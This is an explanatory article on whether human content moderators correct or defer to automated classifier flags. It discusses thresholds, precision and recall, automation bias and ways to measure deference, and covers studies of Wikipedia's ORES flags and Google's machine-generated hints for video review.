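# Whether human moderators correct or defer to automated classifier flags

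## How machine flags reach moderators, and how to tell correction from deference

Content moderators are people, paid or volunteer, who regularly decide whether posts, videos, comments and edits break the rules of the service that hosts them. Large platforms first use classifiers, programs that score how likely each item is to break a rule. When the score passes a set threshold, the system flags the item, and in many cases a moderator then confirms or rejects the flag.

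Platforms use machines to flag content because of the volume. Feerst (2022), in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, cited 500 million tweets a day and more than 700,000 hours of new YouTube video. Platforms keep human moderators because classifiers handle context badly. The same sentence can be a threat from one speaker and a quotation from another.

Moderators are supposed to correct a classifier's mistakes when they review the content it flags, but they often see its label before forming their own judgment and may end up repeating it. Researchers have studied this problem with many set-ups and under many names. Yu, Otto and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of the Effects of AI-Assisted Moderation*, found that mismatched concepts make the results hard to compare, so definitions matter more here than usual.

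### One post through review

When someone uploads a photograph to Instagram, a classifier trained to find nudity gives it a score. A separate system then decides whether to delete the photograph, demote it or send it to a human review team, according to *How enforcement technology works* (2022) by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. If the score stays under every threshold, the photograph stays up, and no moderator sees it unless a user reports it.

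Platforms commonly set two confidence thresholds. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate-speech classifiers that sent content to a reviewer at lower confidence and removed it automatically only at very high confidence. YouTube says its systems may act alone when their confidence is high, but in most cases they flag content to a trained reviewer before anything happens to it. The rules can also combine several scores. Feerst gives the example of a platform that bans nipples. It could send every flagged image to a person, block an image automatically when the model is more than 95% confident, or block it only if the model is also more than 80% confident that there is no baby in the picture.

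Where a platform sets these thresholds determines which errors a human moderator can catch. In one case from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, a user in Brazil posted a picture to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five with visible nipples, under the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. A nudity classifier removed it, although Meta's rules allowed nipples for medical purposes. Meta then improved how its systems read text and other context in images. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), over 30 days in early 2023 this change helped send 2,500 additional items to human review that the system would previously have removed. Moderators may still have removed those items after reviewing them.

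Platforms differ widely in how much moderation they automate. X, formerly Twitter, automatically handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate speech, according to *HateBuffer* (2025), which cites the company's 2024 transparency report. TikTok reported that its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the European Union without human review in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. The figures aren't directly comparable, because X's is a share of flagged posts and TikTok's is a share of violating content, but they indicate that moderators do very different jobs on the two platforms. The balance is also shifting. Meta plans to adopt "AI-first enforcement" where new systems consistently outperform its existing ones, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

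Outsiders often cannot see how moderation is divided between people and automation. Bluesky, a smaller social network, states that it combines the two, but *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) had to use the delay before a label appeared as a proxy for how much human oversight it involved. This is reasonable because a person takes longer than a program, but a slow label does not prove that anyone checked it carefully.

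If the photograph falls between the two thresholds, Meta's software routes it to reviewers with the right language and subject expertise. It also ranks the photograph against other waiting content, giving high priority to potential offline harm and viral spread. The reviewer decides whether the photograph violates policy and, if so, marks which policy it breaks. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022), that label then helps train the classifiers. Google (2022) describes the same loop at YouTube, where machine learning "nominates" content, moderators help "confirm or deny" that it should come down, and the models adapt to their feedback. A moderator who wrongly accepts a flag therefore causes a harmless post to be removed and adds a wrong label to the training data.

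### What the moderator is shown

The machine's output can reach the moderator in several forms, and one screen may combine them:

- The item's presence in the queue. Even with nothing marked on it, the moderator knows that a user or a program suspected it.
- A flag, which makes the machine's suspicion explicit and may name a rule.
- A pre-filled label, meaning an answer already entered in the form, which the moderator may accept, change or delete.
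- Highlighted passages: the words, image region or stretch of video that the system ties to the violation.
- An explanation of why the system flagged the item.
- A score, usually a percentage or a band such as "high", for how confident the system is.

Moderators do nearly all of the judging when flagged items arrive in a queue without labels or highlighting. If the label is pre-filled, a moderator who does nothing accepts it. Highlighting affects what moderators read as well as what they decide, since a moderator with little time will read the marked sentence and perhaps skip the one that shows it is a joke.

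Some of the information on a reviewer's screen provides context rather than a verdict. According to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024), each reviewer gets a queue of posts to evaluate individually, and the company may add background on words that some speakers use as racial slurs and others use for self-empowerment. Unlike a label reading "hate speech, 93%", this background helps the reviewer reason about the post without supplying an answer.

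### Counting the classifier's errors

A classifier makes a false positive when it flags a harmless item and a false negative when it misses a rule-breaking one. Precision is the share of flagged items that really break the rule, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking items that the classifier flags, so false negatives lower it. Lowering the threshold for flagging trades precision for recall, because the classifier catches more violations but also flags more harmless posts.

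Precision is much the easier of the two to estimate. Someone takes a sample of flagged items and judges them again. For recall, someone has to search through the content that nobody flagged, where violations are rare. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gives a sense of the difference. Its researchers judged 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated to be unsafe, against 2.7% of posts drawn at random. (The 83.7% describes Bluesky's whole process, people included, so it is not the precision of a classifier.)

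When violations are rare, a classifier that errs on few posts can still have low precision. Suppose 270 of 10,000 posts (2.7%) break a rule, and a classifier catches 90% of these violations and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless posts. It flags 243 violations and about 389 harmless posts, so its precision is 38% and most of the moderator's queue is harmless. People tend to overlook how rare violations are when they judge a single case, which is called base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) studies how this neglect interacts with the effect of imbalanced classes on people's reliance on AI advice.

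The reversal rate, the share of machine flags or decisions that a human overturns, is the easiest figure for platforms to produce. It means little unless readers know whether the reversals happened at first review or on appeal. At first review, moderators check flags before the platform acts. Appeals cover only finished decisions that users chose to contest, which are a small and unusual sample. In its *DSA Transparency report*, filed under the EU's Digital Services Act, TikTok measures error as the share of decisions overturned, so a wrong decision that nobody overturns counts as accurate.

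### Deference, anchoring and distrust

Deference means following the machine's output when the person, judging alone, would have decided otherwise. It does no harm when the machine is right. Harmful deference is called automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, and it takes two forms. For example, a system might flag a word as a slur at minute two of a ten-minute video. A moderator who accepts the flag even though the word is harmless in context shows automation bias by acceptance. A moderator who stops watching after minute two, and so misses a real threat at minute eight that the system did not flag, shows automation bias by omission.

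A study that counts only decisions on flags will never record omissions, in which a moderator reviews a violating post that the classifier did not flag and misses the violation. If a violating post never enters the queue, the error is due to the classifier and its threshold, not a moderator. Human review of flags can raise the precision of a platform's removals, but it cannot catch violations that never reached a person.

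Anchoring is the pull of a first value or label on a later judgment. It is more general than automation bias because the first value need not come from a machine; a colleague's guess can have the same effect. Anchoring can also be partial. Suppose a moderator would have rated a post's severity 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, but finds a 5 already entered and changes it to 4. The platform's log shows a correction, even though the moderator moved two points toward the machine's rating. In automation bias the source matters, because the person trusts the machine's competence or is glad to leave the work to it. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to show the same label to different people, telling some that it came from a machine and others that it came from a person.

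Long before AI, survey offices had coders check codes already entered on a questionnaire, and methodologists worked out why the coders missed errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applies four of their principles to AI suggestions. People save mental effort, they use shortcuts, their liking for a source can override their reasoning about it, and they expect a system to follow some logic, so a wrong entry looks as if there must be a reason for it. The study could not test the last of these because its design did not show what people assumed about the system.

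People can also make the opposite mistake and distrust a machine that is right. Beck and colleagues recount earlier work in which people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperformed humans overall. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured both mistakes in a question-answering game where human teams could take advice from two AI systems. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. Distrust was therefore the more common mistake in that game, but when both systems gave the same wrong answer, the share of initially correct teams that were misled rose above 10%. It is unclear how closely the players resemble moderators, but the results are a reason not to assume that every human error in these settings comes from too much trust. In moderation, distrust can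 even be mistaken for diligence, because a moderator who rejects many flags looks independent, though some of the flagged posts may be threats that now stay up.

### Why agreement does not show deference

When a moderator accepts a flag, the log entry is the same whether they trusted the classifier or read the post carefully and concluded that it breaks the rule. If the classifier's precision is 95%, a careful, independent moderator will agree with its flags nearly all the time, so a 95% acceptance rate is not evidence of deference.

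*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of human reliance on AI, measures how often people agree with the AI system and how often they switch to its answer after first disagreeing. To measure appropriate reliance, it uses only the cases of initial disagreement, because agreement from the start does not clearly indicate reliance.

Measuring deference therefore requires comparing people's decisions with what they would have decided alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which pools several datasets, makes this comparison in two ways. Where people recorded their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, it counts how often they switched when the advice conflicted with that decision. Where they did not, it compares them with a control group that judged the same cases without AI. Suppose 40% of moderators call a post a violation when it is unflagged and 70% do when it is flagged. The flag could have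 raised that share by at most 60 percentage points and raised it by 30, so the acceptance rate for that post is one half.

Both methods have drawbacks. Asking moderators for a decision before they see the flag changes the task, since they do not normally work that way, and they may be reluctant to change a decision they have already made. Using a control group avoids this problem but shows only an average, so it cannot identify which moderators deferred. *Beyond AI advice* also sets the rate to zero whenever people moved away from the recommendation, which is sensible for measuring acceptance but hides active distrust.

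Another approach is for the researcher or platform to seed errors, by planting wrong machine outputs on items whose correct answer is already known, and count how many the reviewers fail to correct. Beck and colleagues did this with 2,784 crowdworkers, people hired online for short labelling tasks, whom studies often use in place of moderators. The participants checked greenhouse-gas figures rather than moderating content. Each saw ten tables from company reports, each with a reading of a figure "according to the AI", and had to say whether the reading was correct. The researchers had in fact prepared the readings by hand. Only the last seven tables counted towards performance, and four of their readings were wrong.

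The share of planted errors that people caught depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the annotation rules. Testing moderators only with absurd flags will therefore overstate how often they correct the classifier's mistakes.

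That 31% is also hard to interpret as deference, because every participant saw an AI reading and no group did the same tables unaided. Some people may have deferred to the AI, while others may not have understood the rule and would have made mistakes without the AI too. A planted flag is convincing evidence of deference when the item is so plainly harmless that hardly anyone would object to it unprompted. For difficult items, which are what moderators spend their time on, researchers need both the planted error and a comparison group that sees no flag.

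### What a perfect reviewer would reverse

People outside the platforms seldom have experimental data, so they rely on the reversal rate, the share of flags that moderators overturn. A low rate doesn't necessarily indicate rubber-stamping, nor a high one vigilance, because the right rate depends on the classifier's precision. A perfect reviewer would reverse every flag on a harmless item and no others, for a reversal rate of 1 minus precision. That is 10% at 90% precision and 60% at 40% precision. A 10% reversal rate is therefore consistent with perfect review at 90% precision, but at 40% precision it means moderators left most of the classifier's mistakes in place.

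If the reversal rate differs from the benchmark, which is the share of flags that are wrong, moderators must have made mistakes. For example, if they reverse 20% of 1,000 flags when 60% are wrong, they have upheld at least 400 flags on harmless items. In general, the minimum number of mistakes is the gap between the two rates multiplied by the number of flags.

Hitting it proves very little, and the algebra shows why. Let *p* be precision, *a* the share of right flags that moderators accept and *b* the share of wrong flags that they reject. The reversal rate is then

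*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Setting this equal to 1 − *p* and rearranging gives

*p*(1 − *a*) = (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

A team meets the benchmark when its moderators wrongly dismiss as many flags on violations as they wrongly accept on harmless items. It can therefore meet the benchmark with no errors or with many.

If a classifier flags 1,000 items with 40% precision, 400 are violations and 600 are harmless. Suppose two teams each accept 350 of these flags. One team accepts at random, so about 40% of the items it accepts are violations. The other team can tell violations from harmless items, so its percentage is higher.

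| | Accepts at random | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| Violations accepted | 140 | 340 |
| Harmless items accepted | 210 | 10 |
| Violations rejected | 260 | 60 |
| Total errors | 470 | 70 |
| Reversal rate | 65% | 65% |

Both teams reverse 65% of flags, five points above the 60% benchmark, but the random team makes nearly seven times as many errors as the other. If the random team accepted 400 flags instead, it would accept 160 violations and 240 harmless items and reject the other 240 violations. Its reversal rate would then match the benchmark exactly, but it would make 480 errors, ten more than before.

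*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, shows something similar in real data. The AI was right in 75% of trials, so a perfect user would have overridden it in 25%. Participants overrode it in 30.5%, only slightly more often, but most of those overrides were mistakes. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%. That implies they handled the advice properly in about 64% of trials, which is worse than the 75% they would have reached by accepting everything.

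The benchmark depends on the classifier's precision, which a platform may estimate from its moderators' own verdicts, making the test circular. If the platform counts every accepted flag as a true violation, both teams' figures yield a precision of 35%, and the benchmark predicts that they should reverse the other 65%, which is exactly what they did. Any team would pass this test, because the predicted reversal rate is calculated from the team's own reversals.

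### Two rates, and a reference that can be wrong

An evaluator needs to measure appropriate reliance, which means following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure it, stresses that people must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Because a single number would mix the two abilities, the evaluator needs two rates: the share of correct flags that moderators accept and the share of incorrect flags that they reject.

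These rates are 35% and 65% for the team that accepted 350 flags at random, and 85% and about 98% for the discriminating team. If a team ignores the content, its two rates add up to 100% however many flags it accepts, so only a sum above 100% shows discrimination. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) expresses the same idea as a ratio, dividing reliance on correct advice by reliance on wrong advice, with 1 indicating chance. Using the acceptance rates here, the random team scores 1 and the discriminating team scores 51.

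Studies calculate these rates differently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* compares each person's first decision with the AI's advice and sorts the conflicts into four outcomes: people who were right keep their decision or accept wrong advice, and people who were wrong accept correct advice or reject it. It calculates one rate for each group. Beck and colleagues, who recorded no first decision, report undercorrection (the share of wrong suggestions that people accept) and overcorrection (the share of right suggestions that they change). Rates based on first decisions measure deference more closely, because the simpler rates also include mistakes that the person would have made alone. A platform could calculate the simpler rates from a queue that includes items with known answers.

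An interface can change both how often people follow correct advice and how often they override wrong advice without improving their judgment, which is why the two rates are kept separate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people using one of the four interfaces followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With another interface, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. The sums of the two rates, 111.6 and 112.8, are almost the same, so people using the second interface were more willing to follow the AI but hardly better at telling good advice from bad. Because the AI was mostly right, this shift still raised the number of correct decisions, but it would have lowered that number with a classifier whose flags are mostly wrong.

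All of these measures require someone to know which flags are wrong. Beck and colleagues' emissions task nearly meets that requirement, and they chose it partly because experts had settled the answers. Moderation meets it less well. Feerst advises people not to "confuse a subjectivity problem for an accuracy problem", because they can agree on whether a picture shows a dog or a muffin but will not agree in the same way on what counts as hate speech. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of cases that Reddit's moderators contest among themselves, supports his point.

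In May 2023 a Pakistani news outlet shared a Facebook video of a politician calling in parliament for the hanging of public officials, including himself. Meta's automated systems flagged the video 45 times. One reviewer found a violation and another found none. Policy specialists then decided that the video could stay, and the Oversight Board upheld that decision in *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). By the final judgment, all 45 flags were wrong. The reviewer who found a violation may have deferred to the flags, or may have read the speech more literally than the Board did.

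Researchers usually deal with this by building a reference judgment from several people. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two authors judged each post independently and a third resolved their disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.813 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they still needed the third. Errors in the reference can make a moderator's correct decisions look like mistakes. If the reference is wrong on 5% of items, a flawless moderator will appear to make 50 mistakes in 1,000 flags, which is uncomfortably close to the discriminating team's 70.

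The reference judges also have to work without seeing the flag, because people who defer to the same wrong flag will agree with one another. Beck and colleagues point out that studies that infer quality from agreement among annotators may overestimate it when they all saw the same machine suggestion.

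## What a visible flag does to moderators' decisions on Wikipedia

Volunteers check new edits to Wikipedia, and the site's public history shows which ones they undo. Many work from a list where a coloured dot marks edits that a classifier scored as suspicious. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, a 2021 study by TeBlunthuis, Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Halfaker, estimates how much the dot itself changes the chance that someone undoes an edit. The study covers 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020. Its subjects were moderators making real decisions, although their classifier was simple by current standards.

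### The dot and the cutoff

The classifier, called ORES, scores each edit from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be damaging. Its developers trained it partly on edits that volunteers had labelled by hand. A tool called RCFilters then compares the score with three cutoffs and places a dot beside the edit on Wikipedia's Recent Changes page: yellow for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging". Moderators see orange and red by default and can switch yellow on. They can also hide edits below a chosen level.

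The dot comes with no explanation or number. According to draft help text on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker for Wikipedia's software, the less accurate filters find more bad edits but also produce more false positives. Moderators who read this had reason to treat a yellow dot as a weak hint.

The researchers measured the dot's effect with a regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just below and just above a cutoff. Comparing all flagged edits with all unflagged ones would not isolate this effect, because flagged edits are worse on average and moderators would revert (undo) more of them anyway. Suppose the cutoff is 0.50. An edit that scores 0.499 and one that scores 0.501 are nearly alike, but only the second gets a dot. Without the dot, the chance of a revert should rise gradually with the score. If it jumps at 0.50, the dot is the likely cause, provided nothing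 else changes at that score.

For each cutoff the researchers took edits whose scores lay within 0.03 of it and fitted this model:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*·*d* + *τ*·*F* + *g*·*d*·*F*

Here *p* is the chance that someone reverts the edit, and *d* is the edit's score minus the cutoff. *F* is 1 if the edit has the flag and 0 otherwise. The baseline *a* differs between language editions, *b* is the slope below the cutoff, *g* is the change in slope above it, and *τ* is the jump at the cutoff. Since the left side is the logarithm of the odds, the flag multiplies the odds of a revert by *e* to the power *τ*.

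An edit counted as reverted if another editor restored the page to an earlier state within 48 hours. The researchers left out bot edits and cases where people undid their own work. They also had to work out which cutoff was in force when each edit arrived, because Wikipedia's developers changed the cutoffs over time.

### How large the jump is

The model gives these figures for English Wikipedia, with ranges that have a 95% probability of containing the true value:

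| Flag | Chance of a revert just below the cutoff | Chance just above | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% | 3.4 |
| Likely damaging | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% | 2.7 |
| Very likely damaging | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% | 1.5 |

Only the baseline in these figures is specific to English Wikipedia. The model assumes that the jump is the same size in every edition.

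The result for the red flag is the least certain because bots on some editions automatically revert edits that pass the highest cutoff, which may account for part of the jump. The researchers thought a similar problem was unlikely at the lower cutoffs. Huggle, another tool that moderators use against vandalism, also draws on ORES scores, but it sorts edits by its own estimate, so it would not be expected to cause a jump at these particular values.

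*How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used* (Wang and Zhu, 2022) casts more doubt on the size of the effect. Wang and Zhu applied the same method to about 4 million edits from 17 language editions in 2019 and 2020, and confirmed that edits on either side of a cutoff were alike in features such as length and number of external links. They found that each flag raised the chance of a revert, but by far less than in the 2021 study. Their estimates of *τ* were 0.02, 0.03 and 0.18 from the lowest cutoff to the highest, compared with 1.23 at the lowest and 0.41 at the highest in the 2021 study. The red flag raised the chance of a revert by about 3 percentage points.

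The flags' effects differed with the size of the edition. In small editions, with fewer than 100,000 new edits a month, the lowest flag had a *τ* of 1.26, close to the 2021 figure, but the baseline was so low that the flag added only about 2.4 percentage points. In large editions, with more than 500,000 edits a month, the lowest flag had no detectable effect and the red flag added about 3.6 points. Wang and Zhu infer that moderators in large communities use the tool to remove the worst edits quickly, while those in small ones look for anything that might be harmful.

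English Wikipedia is by far the largest edition, so the two studies conflict about the case in the table above, and neither explains why. One speculative explanation is that the cutoffs changed over time and some of those used in the later study may have been out of date for some edits. That would have mixed flagged and unflagged edits together and made the jump smaller. It is safer to conclude only that a visible flag can change what moderators do, and not to assume that the threefold rise applies to other platforms.

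### More looks or harsher judgment

Take the first jump at face value, from about 5.7% to about 17%. It might seem to show moderators tripling their reverts because a machine disapproved of the edit, but a revert needs two things to happen. Someone has to look at the edit, and then that person has to judge against it. The chance of a revert is the product of the two:

chance of a revert = chance that someone looks × chance that they revert it after looking.

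Wikipedia's edit history records only the reverts, so it doesn't show whether a flag leads moderators to check more edits or to judge them differently. Suppose moderators check 10 of every 100 unflagged edits and revert 57% of those, which makes 5.7 reverts. If the yellow dot raises the number checked to 30 and they judge exactly as before, they make 17.1 reverts without deferring to the flag. The totals would be the same if moderators checked 30 of every 100 edits on both sides of the cutoff but reverted 19% of the unflagged edits they checked and 57% of the flagged ones. In that case, the dot would have changed their verdicts. Both effects could also occur together. If the number checked rose from 15 to 26 and the share reverted rose from 38% to 66%, the totals would be nearly the same.

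Moderators may judge flagged edits more harshly partly because they read them more closely, not only because they defer to the flag. A moderator who sees an orange dot may read the edit slowly and notice a changed date they would have missed at a glance.

The higher cutoffs also leave the question open. Just below the orange cutoff, moderators reverted about 25% of edits, so they must have viewed at least that share. The share they viewed could therefore have risen up to fourfold, and a rise of less than twofold would explain the jump in reverts. Even at the red cutoff, increased attention could explain the whole jump.

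TeBlunthuis accepts that both mechanisms are at work, since a flagged edit is more visible and also appears more likely to be damaging. Some evidence suggests that attention matters a good deal. Yellow dots are off by default, so the effect at the lowest cutoff must come from people who turned them on or filtered their list. Someone who filters the list at "maybe damaging" never sees the edit that scored just too low. Wang and Zhu also found that the two lower flags had more effect on articles with few active editors than on busy ones. That would fit if flags mainly draw a reader to edits that no one would otherwise check, though Wang and Zhu also suggest that editors who know an article well review more carefully and rely less on the tool.

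If flags work mainly by drawing moderators' attention, they also draw it away from unflagged edits, because moderators have limited time. Some of the gap at the cutoff may therefore come from fewer reverts below it rather than more above it. The researchers tried to compare overall revert rates before and after the tool's launch, but the rates fluctuated too much to give an answer. Their figures show how an edit with a dot fares compared with a similar one just across the cutoff, but not whether Wikipedia catches more damage with dots than it would without them.

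The risk here is the omission form of automation bias, in which people miss problems that an automated system doesn't flag. Moderators reverted edits just below the orange cutoff about half as often as practically identical edits just above it. Some of the edits they left in place were presumably damaging.

However, moderators did not accept every yellow flag. More than four in five edits just above the lowest cutoff stayed up, some because a person reviewed them and disagreed with the classifier, and others because nobody reviewed them.

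### Whether the extra reverts were mistakes

If moderators were repeating the classifier's false alarms, flags should lead to more bad reverts. The researchers had no independent judgment of which edits were damaging, so they relied on other editors' reactions. They called a revert controversial if a third editor, who had neither made the edit nor reverted it, then undid the revert.

For unregistered editors, the share of reverts that were controversial fell slightly at the two upper cutoffs, from 3.08% to 2.81% at "likely damaging" and from 3.33% to 2.92% at "very likely damaging". The researchers detected no change at the lowest cutoff, or at any cutoff for registered editors without a user page, which is Wikipedia's version of a profile.

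These changes are small. At the orange cutoff, the estimated odds fell by between 3% and 15%, but the researchers' conversion to percentage points for English Wikipedia gave a range from a fall of 0.55 to a rise of 0.27. The result at the red cutoff is statistically firmer, but the bots make it harder to attribute to people.

The finding is evidence against the simplest form of deference, in which moderators revert harmless edits just because they have a dot. If moderators had been doing this, other editors would probably have objected to a larger share of the reverts, and they did not.

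The result is not evidence, as the researchers took it to be, that flags lower the false positive rate of the whole system, meaning the share of good edits that moderators revert. They measured the share of *reverts* that someone contested, and this share can fall while the number of contested reverts rises. For unregistered editors at the orange cutoff, they estimated that moderators reverted 33.5% of edits just below the cutoff and 50.2% just above. Per 1,000 edits, that is 335 reverts without the flag, of which about 10 were contested, and 502 with the flag, of which about 14 were. Since the edits on the two sides are nearly alike, both groups contain about the same number of good edits. If contested reverts stand for mistakes, the flag made the average revert slightly more accurate but still led moderators to revert more good edits.

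Controversial reverts are also only a rough measure of mistakes. A bad revert is counted only if somebody notices it and cares enough to undo it, which may not happen when the edit was a newcomer's small correction to an obscure article. A third editor who sees the same dot may also defer to it, which would hide the error. A controversial revert can also be correct, if the third editor is wrong or is a vandal restoring vandalism. The true rate of bad reverts could be well above 3%, and a flag could change that rate without changing the number of reverts that people contest.

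### Flags and suspicion of the author

A moderator scanning Recent Changes sees more than the dot. An unregistered editor appears as an IP address in place of a username, and a red link marks an editor who has no user page. Moderators have long used such clues to pick out likely vandals, and the researchers worried that they watch these people too closely and others too little. They asked whether flags would weaken the habit. The table gives their average estimates for the chance of a revert:

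| Flag and type of editor | Just below the cutoff | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging, unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging, registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging, unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging, registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging, registered without a user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging, registered with a user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

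At the orange cutoff, the gap between unregistered and registered editors shrinks from 18 percentage points to fewer than 6. TeBlunthuis's explanation is that moderators were already watching unregistered editors, so flagging their edits added little, whereas damage by registered editors had often gone unnoticed until the classifier flagged it.

ORES was biased against unregistered editors and greatly overestimated the chance that their edits were damaging. Its flags still led to more equal treatment, because moderators treated registered and unregistered editors even less equally without them. The bias also means that the figures understate the original unfairness. An unregistered edit was on average less likely to be damaging than a registered one with the same score, yet without a flag moderators reverted it about twice as often.

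Flags narrowed the gap by raising reverts for everyone, especially registered editors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the extra reverts were right, and the controversial-revert measure is a weak way to judge that. At the red cutoff, however, the flag had a somewhat stronger effect on unregistered editors.

User pages showed the opposite pattern. At the yellow cutoff, the flag widened the gap between registered editors without a user page and those with one from under 2 percentage points to nearly 11. The researchers found no clear difference at the higher cutoffs, but they had little data there. Only 687 of the roughly 394,000 edits near the red cutoff came from registered editors with a user page. They offer several explanations. Moderators may never have been unduly suspicious of editors without user pages, leaving no excess suspicion for the flag to reduce. ORES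 was also somewhat biased against these editors, so their flagged edits may have been less damaging than other people's. Or the flag may replace some clues about the author and reinforce others, so that a yellow flag next to the red link for a missing user page looks worse than either alone. The data cannot rule out this last possibility, in which moderators would be combining two weak signals into a confident verdict.

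Wang and Zhu found that the flag narrowed the gap between registered and unregistered editors only at the lowest cutoff, and there the effect depended on the community. The flag reduced the gap in small editions, widened it in medium-sized ones and made no detectable difference in large ones. They point out that about 95% of the edits flagged at the highest level came from unregistered editors, so a flag at that level rarely draws attention to registered editors' edits.

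### The newer scoring models

Wikipedia has since moved towards other classifiers. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) presents a model that works across languages and helps moderators choose which edits to check first. It reports better performance than earlier systems, but this result is about the model's predictions, and moderators can still overlook a better classifier's mistakes.

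Developers have also been adding a "revert risk" filter for editions that never had the ORES damage model. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* contains a test of possible cutoffs on edits from August 2024 to September 2025. The developers set each edition's cutoff so that 15% of unreverted edits would score above it. On German Wikipedia, 595,140 edits scored above the cutoff, and editors had reverted 108,265 of them, or about 18%. Judged by past reverts, roughly 82% of these flags would be wrong. The real proportion is probably lower because some damage goes unreverted, but moderators who trusted this filter as they might trust a red dot would remove many good edits.

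The test uses past decisions, so it cannot show how moderators respond to a visible flag. Once the flag influences their decisions, later tests of this kind will be partly circular, because reverts that the flag prompted will count as correct predictions.

A planned trial described on Wikimedia Phabricator comes closer to studying behaviour. It will test the hypothesis that moderators who get the revert-risk filter through a new dashboard patrol more edits than those without the dashboard. A higher count would show that the filter leads moderators to check more edits, but not whether they judge those edits well. The newer filter still turns a continuous score into an on-or-off flag, so researchers could repeat the 2021 method on it. To separate attention from judgment, they would also need to record which edits moderators opened and then left alone.

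## Pre-filled violation segments in professional video review

A company with its own review staff can assign the same video to several people and compare their decisions, which provides evidence that Wikipedia's public history lacks. Deodhar, Ma and colleagues did this at Google in *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022). They gave working moderators machine-generated hints about where a video might break policy, then checked the moderators' decisions against those of more experienced colleagues. Platforms seldom publish such tests.

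### The moderators and their task

Google's moderators came from two pools, 400 generalists and 150 experts, and all regularly reviewed videos from live queues. The experts worked in quality assurance and had made better decisions over a long period. Unlike the generalists, they had no fixed productivity targets, so they could watch more of each video. One expert and two generalists independently reviewed each test video. The researchers treated the expert's decision as correct and scored the generalists against it.

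Moderators in this operation have to decide about each video as a whole, mark any segment that breaks a policy, and name the policy. The rulebook contains hundreds of narrow policies under headings such as profanity, nudity and violence. Violence alone covers everything from animal abuse to graphic scenes in video games. Moderators struggle to remember all the policies, and they rarely have time to watch a long video in full. They watch the parts that seem likely to contain violations, so they miss brief ones elsewhere, and two moderators may disagree only because they watched different parts.

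### From line graphs to filled-in segments

The hints come from a model that the researchers trained on segments moderators had already marked. The model scores the pictures and sound in a short window of video against each policy, then moves the window forward one frame and repeats, producing a score for every policy at every point in the video. The researchers tuned the model for high recall and relied on moderators to reject the false alarms.

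Their first design, V1, drew these scores as line graphs along the video's timeline. A moderator who saw a peak in the line for nudity could jump to that moment. The graphs covered only seven common policies, because more lines would have cluttered the screen. Moderators could not tell the system that a peak was wrong, and they still had to enter any violation themselves.

V2 does more of the work before the moderator arrives:

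1. For each policy, an algorithm picks the score threshold that catches the most violations while keeping precision at 40% or more. The researchers chose 40% after user studies.
2. Every stretch of video that scores above the threshold becomes a candidate segment.
3. The system merges segments that lie close together, with a gap of less than 3% of the video's length. In a ten-minute video, that is 18 seconds.
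4. It ranks the segments by their highest score and by how serious the suspected violation is, and keeps the top few.
5. It enters these on the timeline, where the moderator can accept or reject each one and add others by hand.

A V2 hint is therefore a pre-filled label with a policy, a start and an end.

### What changed when moderators had hints

The researchers used two sets of videos. One was a sample of live traffic, in which very few videos broke a policy. The other contained only videos with hints, and 13–20% of those broke a policy. All the changes below are relative and concern the generalists' final decision on each video.

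| Comparison | Videos | Precision | Recall | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 against no hints, live traffic | 3,456 | +9.82% | +1.37% | not reported |
| V2 added to V1, live traffic | 2,914 | +9.97% | +5.64% | not reported |
| V1 against no hints, videos with hints | 3,319 | +4.24% | +3.64% | −15.71% |
| V2 added to V1, videos with hints | 682 | +7.02% | +14.30% | −32.27% |

A relative rise of 9.97% would take precision from 60% to 66%, not 70%. Deodhar and colleagues do not publish the starting figures, but the relative changes limit how high they could have been, because neither precision nor recall can exceed 100%. If recall on hinted videos rose by 14.3% with V2, it was at most 87.5% before, so generalists using the line graphs missed at least one violating video in eight. For violence, V2 raised recall by 35%, so recall with V1 was no higher than 74%.

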